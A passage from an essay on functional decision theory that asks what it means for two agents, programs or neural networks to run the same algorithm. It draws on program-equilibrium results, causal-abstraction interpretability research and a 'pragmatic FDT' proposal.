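We could therefore use the checker to determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, relies on a stronger result, that no program can even list all and only the programs that compute a given function. So an agent cannot be sure of confirming a match, however long it searches.

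This limits what an agent can find out, but *Q* and *Z* still either agree on every input or they don't. The result also allows proofs about particular pairs. For example, it is easy to prove that insertion sort and mergesort give the same list. If two programs always stop and have only finitely many inputs, we could in principle test every input, but this soon becomes impractical. A hundred yes-or-no facts about a game can be combined in about 10³⁰ ways, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

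Doubrovinski thinks that counting two programs as the same whenever they compute the same function is too coarse, and that requiring identical code is too fine. He proposes measuring a distance between programs. We turn one program into the other with a series of rewriting rules, each of which must preserve the function of every program, not just the one we are rewriting. The distance depends on the most complicated rule in the series, and we choose the series that keeps that rule as simple as possible. A rule that adds a comment is very simple, but a rule that replaces one long program with an unrelated one must contain enough information to guarantee that the two programs compute the same function.

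This distance partly captures the difference between rewording a method and replacing it, but an FDT agent could not use it. Doubrovinski proves that no program can compute the distance, even roughly, and leaves open whether other measures would be equally good. The distance is also defined only for programs that compute exactly the same function, so it does not cover the agent's hardest cases, which are players who compute nearly the same function as the agent.

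### How much of a mind has to match?

Soares thinks that two players can cooperate without having much in common, because they only need to share a decision algorithm, which is far smaller than a mind. Two people playing a simple game may do the same short calculation about what each outcome is worth, although they would draw quite different pictures if asked. Similarly, a predictor may be able to tell that someone will one-box without knowing what she would draw. Even if a person's mind has no exact copies, the part that handles a simple game could have many.

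If two agents need only share a decision algorithm, FDT is much more relevant to people, who have no perfect twins. But FDT then needs an account of which part of a person is her decision algorithm. If it includes her whole mind, she still has no twins. If it includes too little, she will be treated as the twin of people who decide differently. For example, an FDT agent and a CDT agent both work out the expected value of each act and choose the act with the highest. If sharing that rule were enough, the FDT agent would cooperate with the CDT agent in a prisoner's dilemma, and the CDT agent would defect and leave her with nothing.

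A reasonable answer is that the decision algorithm includes whatever could change the choice in this game and nothing else. It would then include how each agent imagines the alternatives, which is where FDT and CDT differ, but not her drawing style. On this answer, the agent's own workings determine what belongs to the algorithm, so nobody has to choose.

However, what could change a choice depends on which circumstances we consider. An agent's mood may affect her choice when she stands to gain $10 but not when she stands to gain $1,000,000, so it is part of her algorithm only if we include the $10 case. Soares also accepts that someone wavering between decision theories uses much more of her personality to decide than someone who has settled on one. The wavering agent's decision algorithm would be larger, and she would have fewer twins. In Pragmatic FDT, the 2026 proposal, the agent's interests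 determine the choice of fragment.

### Brothers and successive versions of a language model

Bentham's Bulldog asks what FDT recommends when the other player is the agent's brother, a near-exact copy of the agent, or a neighbouring version of the same language model, such as Claude Opus 4.7 playing against Claude Opus 4.6. None of these would meet a requirement of identical code. Two versions of a model might handle a plain prisoner's dilemma alike but differ on a more complicated one, so they could share the relevant part of their algorithm in one game and not in another.

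FDT might treat such players as partly linked. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model of the agent, or some randomness in her choice, weakens the dependence without removing it. They compare this to a cosmic ray that might disturb one of two calculators. Suppose there is a probability *r* that the other player's choice depends on the agent's function and matches hers. Otherwise the other player cooperates with a fixed probability *c*. In the twin dilemma, the agent's expected payoffs are then:

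$$\text{cooperate: } \big(r + (1-r)c\big) \times \$1{,}000{,}000$$

$$\text{defect: } (1-r)c \times \$1{,}000{,}000 + \$1{,}000$$

The terms with *c* cancel, so cooperating is better whenever *r* is above 0.001. With these payoffs, the agent can cooperate with her brother without knowing exactly how similar they are.

Other payoffs make the degree of similarity much more important. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent should then cooperate only if *r* is above one half, and sensible people could easily disagree about whether it is for two brothers.

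*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of games around a number like *r*, which runs from 0 for independent players to 1 for exact copies. It notes that exact copies of a language-model agent would need the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. The researchers also told nine language models how similar the other player supposedly was. Six always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Some models responded to scores that were random noise, so their cooperation is poor evidence that the scores measured anything relevant.

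An FDT agent cannot simply use *r*, which Kundu and colleagues interpret as the likelihood that the other player will change strategy in the same way if she does. They associate this reasoning with EDT. If she estimated *r* from how often two players agree, she would also have to treat eye colour as a link, so she still needs the measure of similarity that Bentham's Bulldog doubts she can have.

The duplicate in Bentham's Bulldog's paradox is an easier case. The duplicate and the agent were psychologically identical until the game began. If only chance can make the two choose differently, the agent can set *r* a little below 1.

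### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied a setting in which players can act on such comparisons. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's code before it cooperates or defects. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, uses the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. His program cooperates if the two files are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate and, with Critch's payoffs, get 2 each. A player who submitted anything else would get at most 1, because the other player's program would defect.

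This program applies the identical-code standard and has the same weakness. As Critch points out, two such programs defect against each other if one contains a single extra comment. They also defect if one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of files with a search for a proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need the other to go first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this puzzle, and all of them initially got it wrong.

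The explanation is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb about formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system proves "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it also proves *S*. The argument about the FairBots has four steps.

1. Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first.
2. Each FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. The system can therefore prove that if *A* is provable, *B* is true, and that if *B* is provable, *A* is true.
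3. It follows that the system can prove "if *A and B* is provable, then *A and B* is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves *A and B*. Both FairBots find proofs, and both cooperate.

This argument doesn't require the two FairBots to have the same code. They can be written in different programming languages, and can even use different formal systems as long as those systems have enough in common.

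FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it scores 2 when it could have scored 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault, because many things "cooperate" without responding to anyone. For example, a person with a cold has no reason to infect her friends in return for the virus not making her sicker. Their improved program, PrudentBot, therefore cooperates only if it also finds a second proof, that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

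The second proof is particularly relevant to FDT because it helps to distinguish a player whose choice responds to its opponent's from one whose choice merely happens to match. To do this, PrudentBot has to check how the other program would behave in a different game. An FDT agent likewise has to look beyond the present game to tell a twin from a program that always cooperates.

Later work made this kind of cooperation more practical. Critch proved that it still works when programs can search only for proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, put the theory of such limited programs into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, uses no proofs. His program cooperates outright with a small probability,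 and otherwise does whatever its opponent would do against it, which it can find out by simulation. If two such programs meet and the probability is 1%, they run about 100 nested simulations on average before one cooperates outright and all the others copy it.

Players can sometimes cooperate without seeing each other's full code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), players receive only a measure of how different they are, and can cooperate if that measure is below a threshold. Duclaux and colleagues give each program partial information about its opponent. In their experiments, more information makes more cooperation possible.

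Together these results show that programs can cooperate without anyone deciding whether they run the same algorithm. FairBot only needs to establish whether its opponent will cooperate. An FDT agent in the twin dilemma could similarly look for a proof that the mergesort player will choose as she does.

But in a program game, each program reads the other, so a player's choice of program causally affects what the other player's program does. A CDT agent could therefore submit FairBot too. In the twin dilemma, neither player's choice causally affects the other's, and FDT recommends cooperation only because of subjunctive dependence. FairBot's success doesn't show that such dependence exists.

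Barasz and colleagues also warn against concluding that intelligent agents in general would cooperate. Their setting assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code, and the proofs might take impossibly long to find. It also assumes the facts that MacAskill questioned, because the rules of the game specify which program each player runs and which output counts as cooperating. An agent can use a proof about FairBot to predict a machine only if the machine runs FairBot's code, and nobody has the code for a brain.

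## Can we tell which algorithm a neural network or a brain runs?

Nobody has the code for a brain, but researchers can inspect every detail of the artificial neural networks they build. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, each of which combines numbers from the layer before and passes a number on to the next. Nobody writes the network's method by hand. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons until the outputs are right, and researchers then have to work out how the network produces those outputs. They can record any number inside the network, change it and run the network again. Cognitive scientists have nothing like this access to brains, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. So if there are plain facts about which algorithm a system runs, neural networks are a good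 place to look for them.

### Swapping internal states

A network's inputs and outputs show only which function it computes. To find its algorithm, researchers often use *causal abstraction*, a theory that *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out in general form. The theory describes both the algorithm and the network as sets of variables, with rules for how they depend on each other. A mapping pairs each variable in the algorithm with some part of the network's activity. The network implements the algorithm if changing that part affects the network's output in the same way as changing the variable affects the algorithm's output. This is close to Chalmers's account of implementation, but it adds a practical experiment called an *interchange intervention*.

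Suppose a language model has to complete "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". A simple algorithm for this task has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm answers with the name in the other position. To test whether the model runs this algorithm, we pick a part of its activity that might hold the variable. We run the model on another sentence and record that part. Then we run it on the sentence about Juana and Kristi, and overwrite the same part with the recorded values.

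| Run | Giver | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to | second | Juana |
| Ana and Tom found a book. Ana gave it to | first | Tom |
| Juana's sentence, with the variable from Ana's | first | Kristi |

After the swap, the algorithm predicts "Kristi", which is the right answer to neither sentence. If the model still outputs "Juana", the part we swapped made no difference. If it outputs "Tom", we probably copied a name instead of the giver's position.

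The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps that have the predicted effect:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|X|^{2}}\sum_{b\in X}\sum_{s\in X}\mathbf{1}\big[N(b\leftarrow s)=A(b\leftarrow s)\big]$$

*X* is the set of inputs. *N*(*b* ← *s*) is the network's output on input *b* after we insert the state it had on input *s*, and *A*(*b* ← *s*) is the algorithm's output after the matching swap. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. For large networks, researchers test a sample of pairs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that this average doesn't show where the failures are. A network could score 95% and still differ from the algorithm in every case that resembles Newcomb's problem.

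Researchers have used such swaps to find recognisable algorithms. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that takes two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs match or neither does. One natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. The swaps confirmed that the network works this way, but only after the researchers rotated one of its layers, which means they described its activity along new axes, each a weighted mixture of neurons. They did this because no separate groups of neurons corresponded to the two comparisons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) concludes that the language model Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as months.

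### If any mapping is allowed, every algorithm fits

A rotation is a mild way of redescribing a layer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any redescription is allowed, however complicated, as long as distinct states stay distinct. They proved that a network then implements every algorithm for its task, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as sentences can.
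2. No layer loses any information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some state that would lead to it.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network already gives the right answer to every input.

The proof relies on the fact that a single real number can carry unlimited information. The mapping redescribes each layer so that each new coordinate identifies the layer's whole state. Any coordinate can then supply the value of any variable the algorithm has reached. A swap combines coordinates from different runs, usually in a way that no ordinary run would produce. The mapping can assign this new combination to a pattern of neural activity that makes the rest of the network give whatever answer the algorithm predicts, and there are always enough unused patterns to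 do this.

This resembles Putnam's grouping of a rock's states, because the mapping computes the required answer and then assigns the states to fit it. Geiger and colleagues call the theorem "an even stronger triviality argument". Putnam's rock matched an automaton only on a single run, whereas the network matches the algorithm on every input and after every swap of states that its inputs can produce.

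Putnam's construction works even on a rock with no abilities, but the theorem's fifth assumption requires the network to already solve the task. So the theorem implies that a network that adds is running every method of addition that would fit inside it, but not that it is also playing chess. The proof also needs numbers with unlimited digits, which no physical computer can store. Chalmers requires the matching parts to be separate regions of the network, but in the theorem's construction each new coordinate can depend on every neuron in a layer. Requiring separate regions would block this construction, but it would also rule out the comparison algorithm that researchers could find only by rotating a layer.

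Sutter and colleagues then tried to find such mappings in practice, using the task about givers and names and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers). They trained a neural network to serve as the mapping, so that the swaps would come out as the algorithm predicts. On untrained models with random connection strengths, which could not do the task, the mapping scored 100% at every size.

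The theorem does not cover these random models because they fail its fifth assumption. The mapping itself seems to have learned the task, with the model serving only to deliver the answers. The same problem arises with Aaronson's chess-playing waterfall.

An FDT agent who relied on the score could therefore make a mistake. Suppose a predictor fills box B according to what an untrained network outputs, and some mapping gives that network a perfect score for the agent's algorithm. The predictor never uses the mapping, so the network's output is unrelated to what the agent will choose, and she should take both boxes. If she draws an arrow to the prediction in her graph because of the score, she takes one box and loses $1,000. If the predictor did apply the mapping, an arrow might well belong in the graph, but it would go to the network and the mapping together.

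The theorem causes a different problem for versions of FDT that require twins to share an algorithm in order to exclude systems such as the alphabetical agent. If any mapping is allowed, every large enough network that computes the agent's function also runs her algorithm, so the requirement excludes almost nothing. The official version of FDT requires only a shared function, so it is not affected, because the function the network computes is a given in the theorem.

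### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found far more than one explanation even with very simple mappings, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. The networks are small enough for a computer to check every possible *circuit*, meaning a part of the network that connects inputs to the output.

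In one network, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Méloux and colleagues also tried starting with two candidate algorithms instead, and looked for places in the network where swaps would have the predicted effects. Both algorithms scored perfectly, and there were 159 ways to fit them to the neurons.

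In another network they tested 56 logical formulas for XOR, and four fitted perfectly. In the first, one neuron computes "at least one input is true", another computes "not both are true", and the network outputs true when both conditions hold. In the second, the same two neurons compute "neither is true" and "both are true", and the network outputs true when both conditions fail. The second formula only relabels the first, like reading an AND gate as an OR gate. The other two formulas are also relabellings of each other, so the four describe only two methods. The longer method computes XOR and then redundantly checks again that at least one input is true. All four formulas give the same output for each of the four possible inputs, so an FDT agent who cares only about functions can ignore the choice between them.

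The number of explanations rose steeply with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median went from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal way of fitting an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had fewer neurons to spare for each. This gives some reason to hope that a system making many kinds of decisions would have fewer explanations than one that only computes XOR, though the experiment did not test this.

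The problem seems to persist in larger models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. In Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits that differ in structure but are functionally interchangeable. If this were always true, many of the competing explanations would describe the same mechanism, and FDT could treat them as equivalent. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its own alternative circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

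### Is there no fact, or have we not found it?

When researchers find several explanations of a system, there may still be a fact that decides between them, because the researchers may have run too few tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A system copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Someone who only removes parts and checks whether the rest still gives the right output will find that either A or B alone is enough. These two explanations are equally small, so preferring the smallest one does not help.

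To settle the matter, we run one more experiment in which we set the input to 1 and force A to 0. The output stays 1 because B still carries the signal, so the system does not rely on A alone. If we force B to 0 instead, the output also stays 1, so the system does not rely on B alone either. The system therefore had two working pathways even before we tested it.

Sutter and colleagues' theorem is different because every algorithm for the task already passes every test that uses the permitted kind of swap, so more swaps would not help. The XOR networks are a mixed case. Méloux and colleagues knew every connection strength, so no physical detail was left to discover, but stricter tests might eliminate some of the explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest, for example, requiring an explanation to include a reason for leaving out parts of the network.

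For brains, the main obstacle is still that we know too little about them. The neuroscientist David Marr argued in the 1970s and early 1980s that we should study systems such as vision at three levels. The *computational* level describes what the system computes and why, the *algorithmic* level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the *implementational* level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. A cash register, for example, computes sums. It might do so by adding decimal digits from right to left and carrying, and it might be made of gears or circuits. Knowing what happens at one level often doesn't tell us what happens at the others. FDT's official definition belongs to the computational level, but the phrase "the same algorithm" belongs to the algorithmic level.

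Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether the methods of neuroscience could uncover an algorithm that people already knew. They applied popular data analysis methods to a simulation of an early microprocessor running video games. In one experiment they disabled transistors one at a time and found some that were essential to *Donkey Kong* but not to the other games. These transistors did general jobs, such as helping to add numbers, rather than anything specific to *Donkey Kong*. The methods found patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

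Engineers understand this chip from its overall logic down to its transistors, so there were facts to find and the methods missed them. Methods for finding circuits in neural networks can be unreliable too. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples with others that have the same meaning can substantially change which circuit the search finds. A circuit that changes with the researcher's choice of examples is weak evidence about the network, whether or not a single best explanation exists.

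An FDT agent can deal with not knowing whether the predictor's model computes her function more easily than with there being no fact about whether it does. Suppose she gives a probability of *q* that it does. With the usual payoffs, one-boxing is better whenever *q* is above about 0.1%, so she doesn't need to understand her own brain very well. But if nothing determines whether the model computes her function, it is unclear what *q* is the probability of.

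### Which mappings should count?

Many researchers avoid Sutter and colleagues' result by allowing only linear mappings, such as rotations. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) does so because a successful match establishes less when looser mappings are allowed, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how much its linear mappings can stretch the data. Some evidence supports this restriction. As the largest Pythia model in Sutter and colleagues' experiment learned the task about names, the linear mapping's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most complicated mapping scored nearly 100% throughout.

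But a linear mapping can miss an algorithm that a network uses. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that memorise sequences by storing each symbol as a direction and its position as a size. A linear mapping cannot separate the positions. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stored an algorithm's variable in a non-linear form, so linearity may be a good rule for language models without being part of what it means to run an algorithm. It would be odd if an FDT agent's twin no longer counted as running the same algorithm merely because it stored the same variable along a curve.

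Choosing between explanations by their simplicity has a similar weakness. More complicated mappings usually score higher, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much more accurate a mapping must be to justify its extra complexity. Méloux and colleagues also found that choosing the simplest explanation did not solve the problem, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

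Testing the mapping on new inputs seems more promising. Sutter and colleagues repeated their experiment with the largest model, training the mapping on one set of names and testing it on a completely different set. With the random model, even the complicated mapping now failed. With the trained model, the complicated mapping still scored 100%, and a linear one did reasonably well. The test distinguished a model that could do the task from one whose mapping had only memorised the answers, and nobody had to decide in advance how complicated a mapping may be.

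Geiger and colleagues defend a version of this idea. They are willing to say that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some mapping fits to it, but they think few of these algorithms explain what it does. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether both pairs match or both differ. If she does this by judging whether each pair matches and then comparing the two results, we should expect her to do equally well when arrows replace the faces. An algorithm that we read into her brain with a contrived mapping would give us no reason to expect this.

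This suits FDT, because an FDT agent also needs to know what another system would do in cases that nobody has observed. It also avoids the trouble with eye colour. Changing someone's eye colour would not change her choice, so eye colour would fail an interchange test even if the correlation held for every new person. The swaps can give the agent evidence about what each system is computing, which she needs before she can draw the arrows, but they cannot show that two separate systems depend on a common function, because a swap inside one has no effect on the other.

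However, "new inputs" can mean new names in the same sentence, new kinds of sentence, or new tasks altogether. A mapping might pass with new names and fail with new tasks, so the agent would have to decide how far a match must extend. Geiger and colleagues expect the right limits on mappings to vary with the kind of system and task, and think they depend on what we want to explain.

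## Can the agent's own purposes fix the right description?

Some defenders of FDT have proposed letting the decision itself pick out the description, since an FDT agent wants a description that helps her choose well. The most detailed proposal is pragmatic FDT, a 2026 answer to MacAskill and to Bentham's Bulldog. The agent asks only whether she can find a match between her decision process and something else in the world, check that the match holds, and gain by acting on it. This version drops the attempt to define when two algorithms are the same, and it sets counterpossibles aside.

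### The four steps of pragmatic FDT

The match is an isomorphism, like the one between MacAskill's two calculators. If *f* is the agent's decision function, *g* is a function that some other part of the world computes, and the map *φ* relabels both inputs and outputs, then for every input *x* that the map covers,

$$g(\varphi(x)) = \varphi(f(x)).$$

The map works on groups of inputs and outputs, so every way of typing "2 + 2" counts as one input, no matter who presses the keys or how hard they press. The map can also be partial. If one calculator has a key that the other lacks, the map leaves that key out. In the twin dilemma, the agent could match every detail of her twin's thinking with her own, but she only needs to know that they will either both cooperate or both defect.

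With this definition in hand, the agent goes through four steps.

1. She works out which act CDT recommends and what its expected utility is. This is her baseline.
2. She searches for isomorphisms between her decision process and parts of the world that are likely to hold.
3. For each isomorphism, she looks for the version of *f* with the highest expected utility, on the assumption that choosing *f* also sets *g*. She gives this assumption a weight *q*, her probability that the isomorphism holds. With probability 1 − *q*, the world behaves as CDT says it does.
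4. An isomorphism is *exploitable* if its best *f* beats the baseline. She acts on the exploitable isomorphism with the highest expected utility, and if there are none, she does what CDT recommends.

### A simulator and a gene

Suppose the agent is 99% sure that Newcomb's predictor has run a faithful simulation of her. Apart from that, she thinks box B is as likely to contain $1,000,000 as to be empty. CDT recommends taking both boxes, which it values at $501,000. If the simulation is faithful, one-boxing gets her $1,000,000, and if it isn't, one-boxing is worth $500,000 on average. The expected value of one-boxing is therefore 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $500,000, or $995,000. This is more than $501,000, so she takes one box.

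Now suppose the predictor only checks for a gene that correlates 99.9% with two-boxing. The only isomorphism that could help would pair the agent's decision with her gene. To confirm it, she would have to see her gene change with her decision, and it doesn't. So she falls back on CDT and takes both boxes. She smokes in the smoking lesion problem for the same reason.

FDT was designed to give these verdicts, but step 4 needs a repair before it gives them reliably. Suppose the agent knows that agents like her usually one-box, and so is nearly certain that box B is full. CDT then values two-boxing at almost $1,001,000. One-boxing is worth at most $1,000,000, so the isomorphism no longer counts as exploitable and she takes both boxes. Once she sees this, she should expect box B to be empty. The baseline then drops to about $1,000 and one-boxing becomes the better choice again, so the advice keeps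 switching between the two.

The repair is to value both acts in the same way, with weight *q* on the isomorphism in each case. One-boxing is then ahead by

$$q \times \$1{,}000{,}000 - \$1{,}000,$$

however full she expects the box to be. The rest of this section uses the repaired rule.

### What keeps out the accidental matches?

The word "exploitable" is meant to exclude MacAskill's example of the US economy. An agent can exploit an isomorphism only if she understands its inputs and outputs and knows how changing her function would affect the world and her own utility. Nobody has described such an isomorphism between a brain and an economy, or given a reason to think one exists.

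That is probably right about the economy, but the prospect of gain is not what excludes it. In the version of Newcomb's problem where a coin toss decided whether box B is full, the agent could pair a full box with "one-box" and an empty box with "two-box". If she gives this pairing even a 1% chance of holding, the expected value of one-boxing is $9,000 higher, so the pairing is exploitable. The opposite pairing is just as credible. If she weighed the two together, they would cancel, and two-boxing would be $1,000 better, as it should be. But she evaluates isomorphisms one at a time, so if her search found only the first pairing, she would one-box and forgo $1,000.

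Step 2 requires that an isomorphism be *likely* to hold. This would protect her, but it would also exclude some isomorphisms she should consider. If there is only a 10% chance that a predictor has simulated her, the isomorphism is unlikely to hold, yet one-boxing is still $99,000 better in expectation. So she can't ignore every improbable isomorphism. She has to give the coin toss a probability close to zero and the predictor a probability of 10%, and she can't derive either number from her purposes.

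Pragmatic FDT relies on the methods people already use to judge whether two processes compute the same function. An exact copy or a faithful simulation hardly needs checking. The same code will behave alike on two machines unless they differ in a relevant way, such as how they handle very large numbers. Two chess engines with different code might always choose the same move. Two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike only to a low offer, which is enough if the agent cares only about that offer. When the agent can't look inside a process, she can try many inputs and search for one that makes its output differ from her own. If a predictor claims a good record, she can run randomised trials to find out whether its predictions depend on how people decide or on something like a gene.

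In such a trial, we might pick half of a group of people at random and persuade them to one-box before the predictor examines the group. The predictions for that half will change if the predictor is running simulations and stay the same if it is looking at genes. This is an ordinary causal experiment, and its result is a counterfactual fact about what the predictor would have done if people had been inclined to decide differently.

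So requiring the agent to be able to build and check an isomorphism does bring in causal and counterfactual facts, but they are much less mysterious than the fact MacAskill says is missing. According to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, FDT counts a correlation only if it would be different in the logically impossible worlds where the agent's algorithm has a different output. Pragmatic FDT replaces those worlds with experiments somebody could carry out.

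However, the experiments aren't enough to justify one-boxing. A CDT agent could read the results, agree that the predictor tracks how people decide, and still take both boxes, because her choice comes after the prediction. The two agents differ over the assumption in step 3 that choosing *f* also sets *g*, and no trial tests that assumption.

Step 3 still requires the agent to suppose that her function returns something it may not return. Pragmatic FDT is meant to contain this problem by setting fixed limits on the agent's reasoning, so that she never follows a false supposition far enough to reach a contradiction. CDT similarly sets the variable for an act and ignores whatever caused the act.

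### Does "it pays" settle anything?

A defender of pragmatic FDT might offer an independent argument for step 3, that agents who act on these isomorphisms end up richer. Clifton and a co-author are sceptical of arguments of this type. They examine principles that require a way of forming beliefs or making decisions to "perform well" in some sense, and argue that such principles give little guidance about what to do. Everyone can agree that it is bad to take a series of actions that one is certain is worse than some alternative, but people disagree about what the alternative would have led to.

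In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent holds the contents of box B fixed and finds that one-boxing loses $1,000, while a pragmatic FDT agent assumes the contents vary with her choice and finds that one-boxing gains $999,000. Each can say that her own theory performs better, but neither comparison shows which of the two an agent should make.

Another critic argues that good performance is no reason to count two systems as one agent. If it were, we could count everyone with a certain gene as a single agent and praise that agent for how well it does when its members all choose alike, which would be silly. One reply is that carriers of a gene do not all make the same decision, so treating them as one agent is a mistake. I think most people will find this reply convincing, but it relies on a fact about the carriers, not on anyone's purposes.

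Purposes are more useful when several matches really hold and the agent has to choose among them. In the giving game, the two players' functions matched on one grouping of the voltages but not on the other, and FDT seemed to need a reason to prefer one grouping. Pragmatic FDT doesn't need one, because one partial match is enough. The other player gives $100 in exactly the situations where the agent does, so it is worth it for the agent to give everything. The lack of a match on the other grouping gives her no reason to give less.

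### Better and better predictors

MacAskill also objects that, across a series of predictors each slightly more sophisticated than the last, FDT must at some point switch from two-boxing to one-boxing. He finds it implausible that such a small difference could matter so much. The pragmatic FDT response is an attempt to use this objection in the theory's favor. Pragmatic FDT implies that the advice can switch more than once.

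| How the predictor works | What the agent can exploit | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Looks only at nationality | Nothing, since her choice doesn't affect her nationality | two-box |
| Is a perceptive person who relies on instinct | A real but limited connection | usually two-box |
| Runs a faithful simulation | The simulation chooses as she does | one-box |
| Runs a simulation, but she can tell whether she is in it | She can one-box if simulated and two-box if real | two-box |

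The agent two-boxes at both ends of the range, but for different reasons. She has no influence over the first predictor, while she has enough over the last to fill box B and then take both boxes, for $1,001,000. On this view the switches are harmless, because each occurs where an isomorphism she can exploit appears or changes.

Demski's simpler answer to MacAskill is that every theory that compares expected values will sometimes switch its advice after a tiny change. In the formula above, the advantage of one-boxing grows steadily with *q*, and the advice switches when that advantage passes zero, at *q* = 0.1%.

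But the same formula casts doubt on the table's second row. If there is even a 0.2% chance that the perceptive person's guess matches whatever the agent finally does, the agent should take one box. Two-boxing makes sense only if the guess hardly depends on her final choice, perhaps because she would make the same impression either way. The agent would like to convey that she will one-box if the predictor is perceptive enough to see that she will, and two-box otherwise, but this is hard to convey to a stranger.

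An agent must also be able to carry out the function she selects. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man is stranded in the desert, and a driver will rescue him only if she judges that he will pay her once they reach town. He would do best to look trustworthy and then keep his money, but if he is a poor actor, his best available plan may be to become truly willing to pay, for instance by dwelling on his gratitude.

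### Can two searchers both be right?

Pragmatic FDT openly allows agents with different abilities to reach different decisions. Suppose two people face the same simulating predictor. One discovers the isomorphism, takes one box and gets the million. The other searches just as honestly but finds nothing, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Both have followed the four steps correctly, so we could call both rational, as we would two doctors who chose different treatments because only one had seen the X-ray.

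The comparison with the doctors suggests that there was a fact for the second person to find. If we told her about the simulation, she would want to change her choice, and she would think her earlier search had missed something. Pragmatic FDT therefore lets an agent act sensibly without knowing what depends on her function, but it doesn't make the answer depend on her search.

The problem is harder when the two searchers are playing each other. Suppose they are alike except that one searches for ten minutes and the other for one. The isomorphism between them takes five minutes to find, so the one-minute searcher finds nothing and defects. If the ten-minute searcher ignores the difference in their searches, she cooperates and gets nothing. If she takes it into account, she sees that they won't act alike and defects too, and both get $1,000. How an agent searches is part of how she decides,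 so an isomorphism between two pragmatic FDT agents may hold only if both can find it.

The inventor of pragmatic FDT admits that cases like this limit the theory. An agent may be unable to find a true and useful isomorphism, and in everyday life she will often find none and do what CDT recommends. She also can't assume that she would find every isomorphism, because this can lead to contradictions. Finding one might require her to prove that her own reasoning is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic. Finding one might also amount to proving that she will take the worse option. Or someone might arrange matters so that the isomorphism exists if and only if she can't find it.

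A predictor can also be designed to defeat the theory itself. In step 3, the agent treats *f* and *g* as though she could set them together, then picks the best result. A predictor who rewarded her for picking her second-best option would defeat this method, because whatever she ranked second would become the best. This failure is less worrying than the others, because one can invent a predictor to punish any decision theory.

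### Choosing the agent's source code

Another proposal replaces the agent's purposes with those of an imaginary programmer. A defender of FDT suggested in 2020 that questions in decision theory are about what source code to run. On this view, a prediction depends on an agent to the extent that it relies on correlations that would hold whatever source code was chosen for her.

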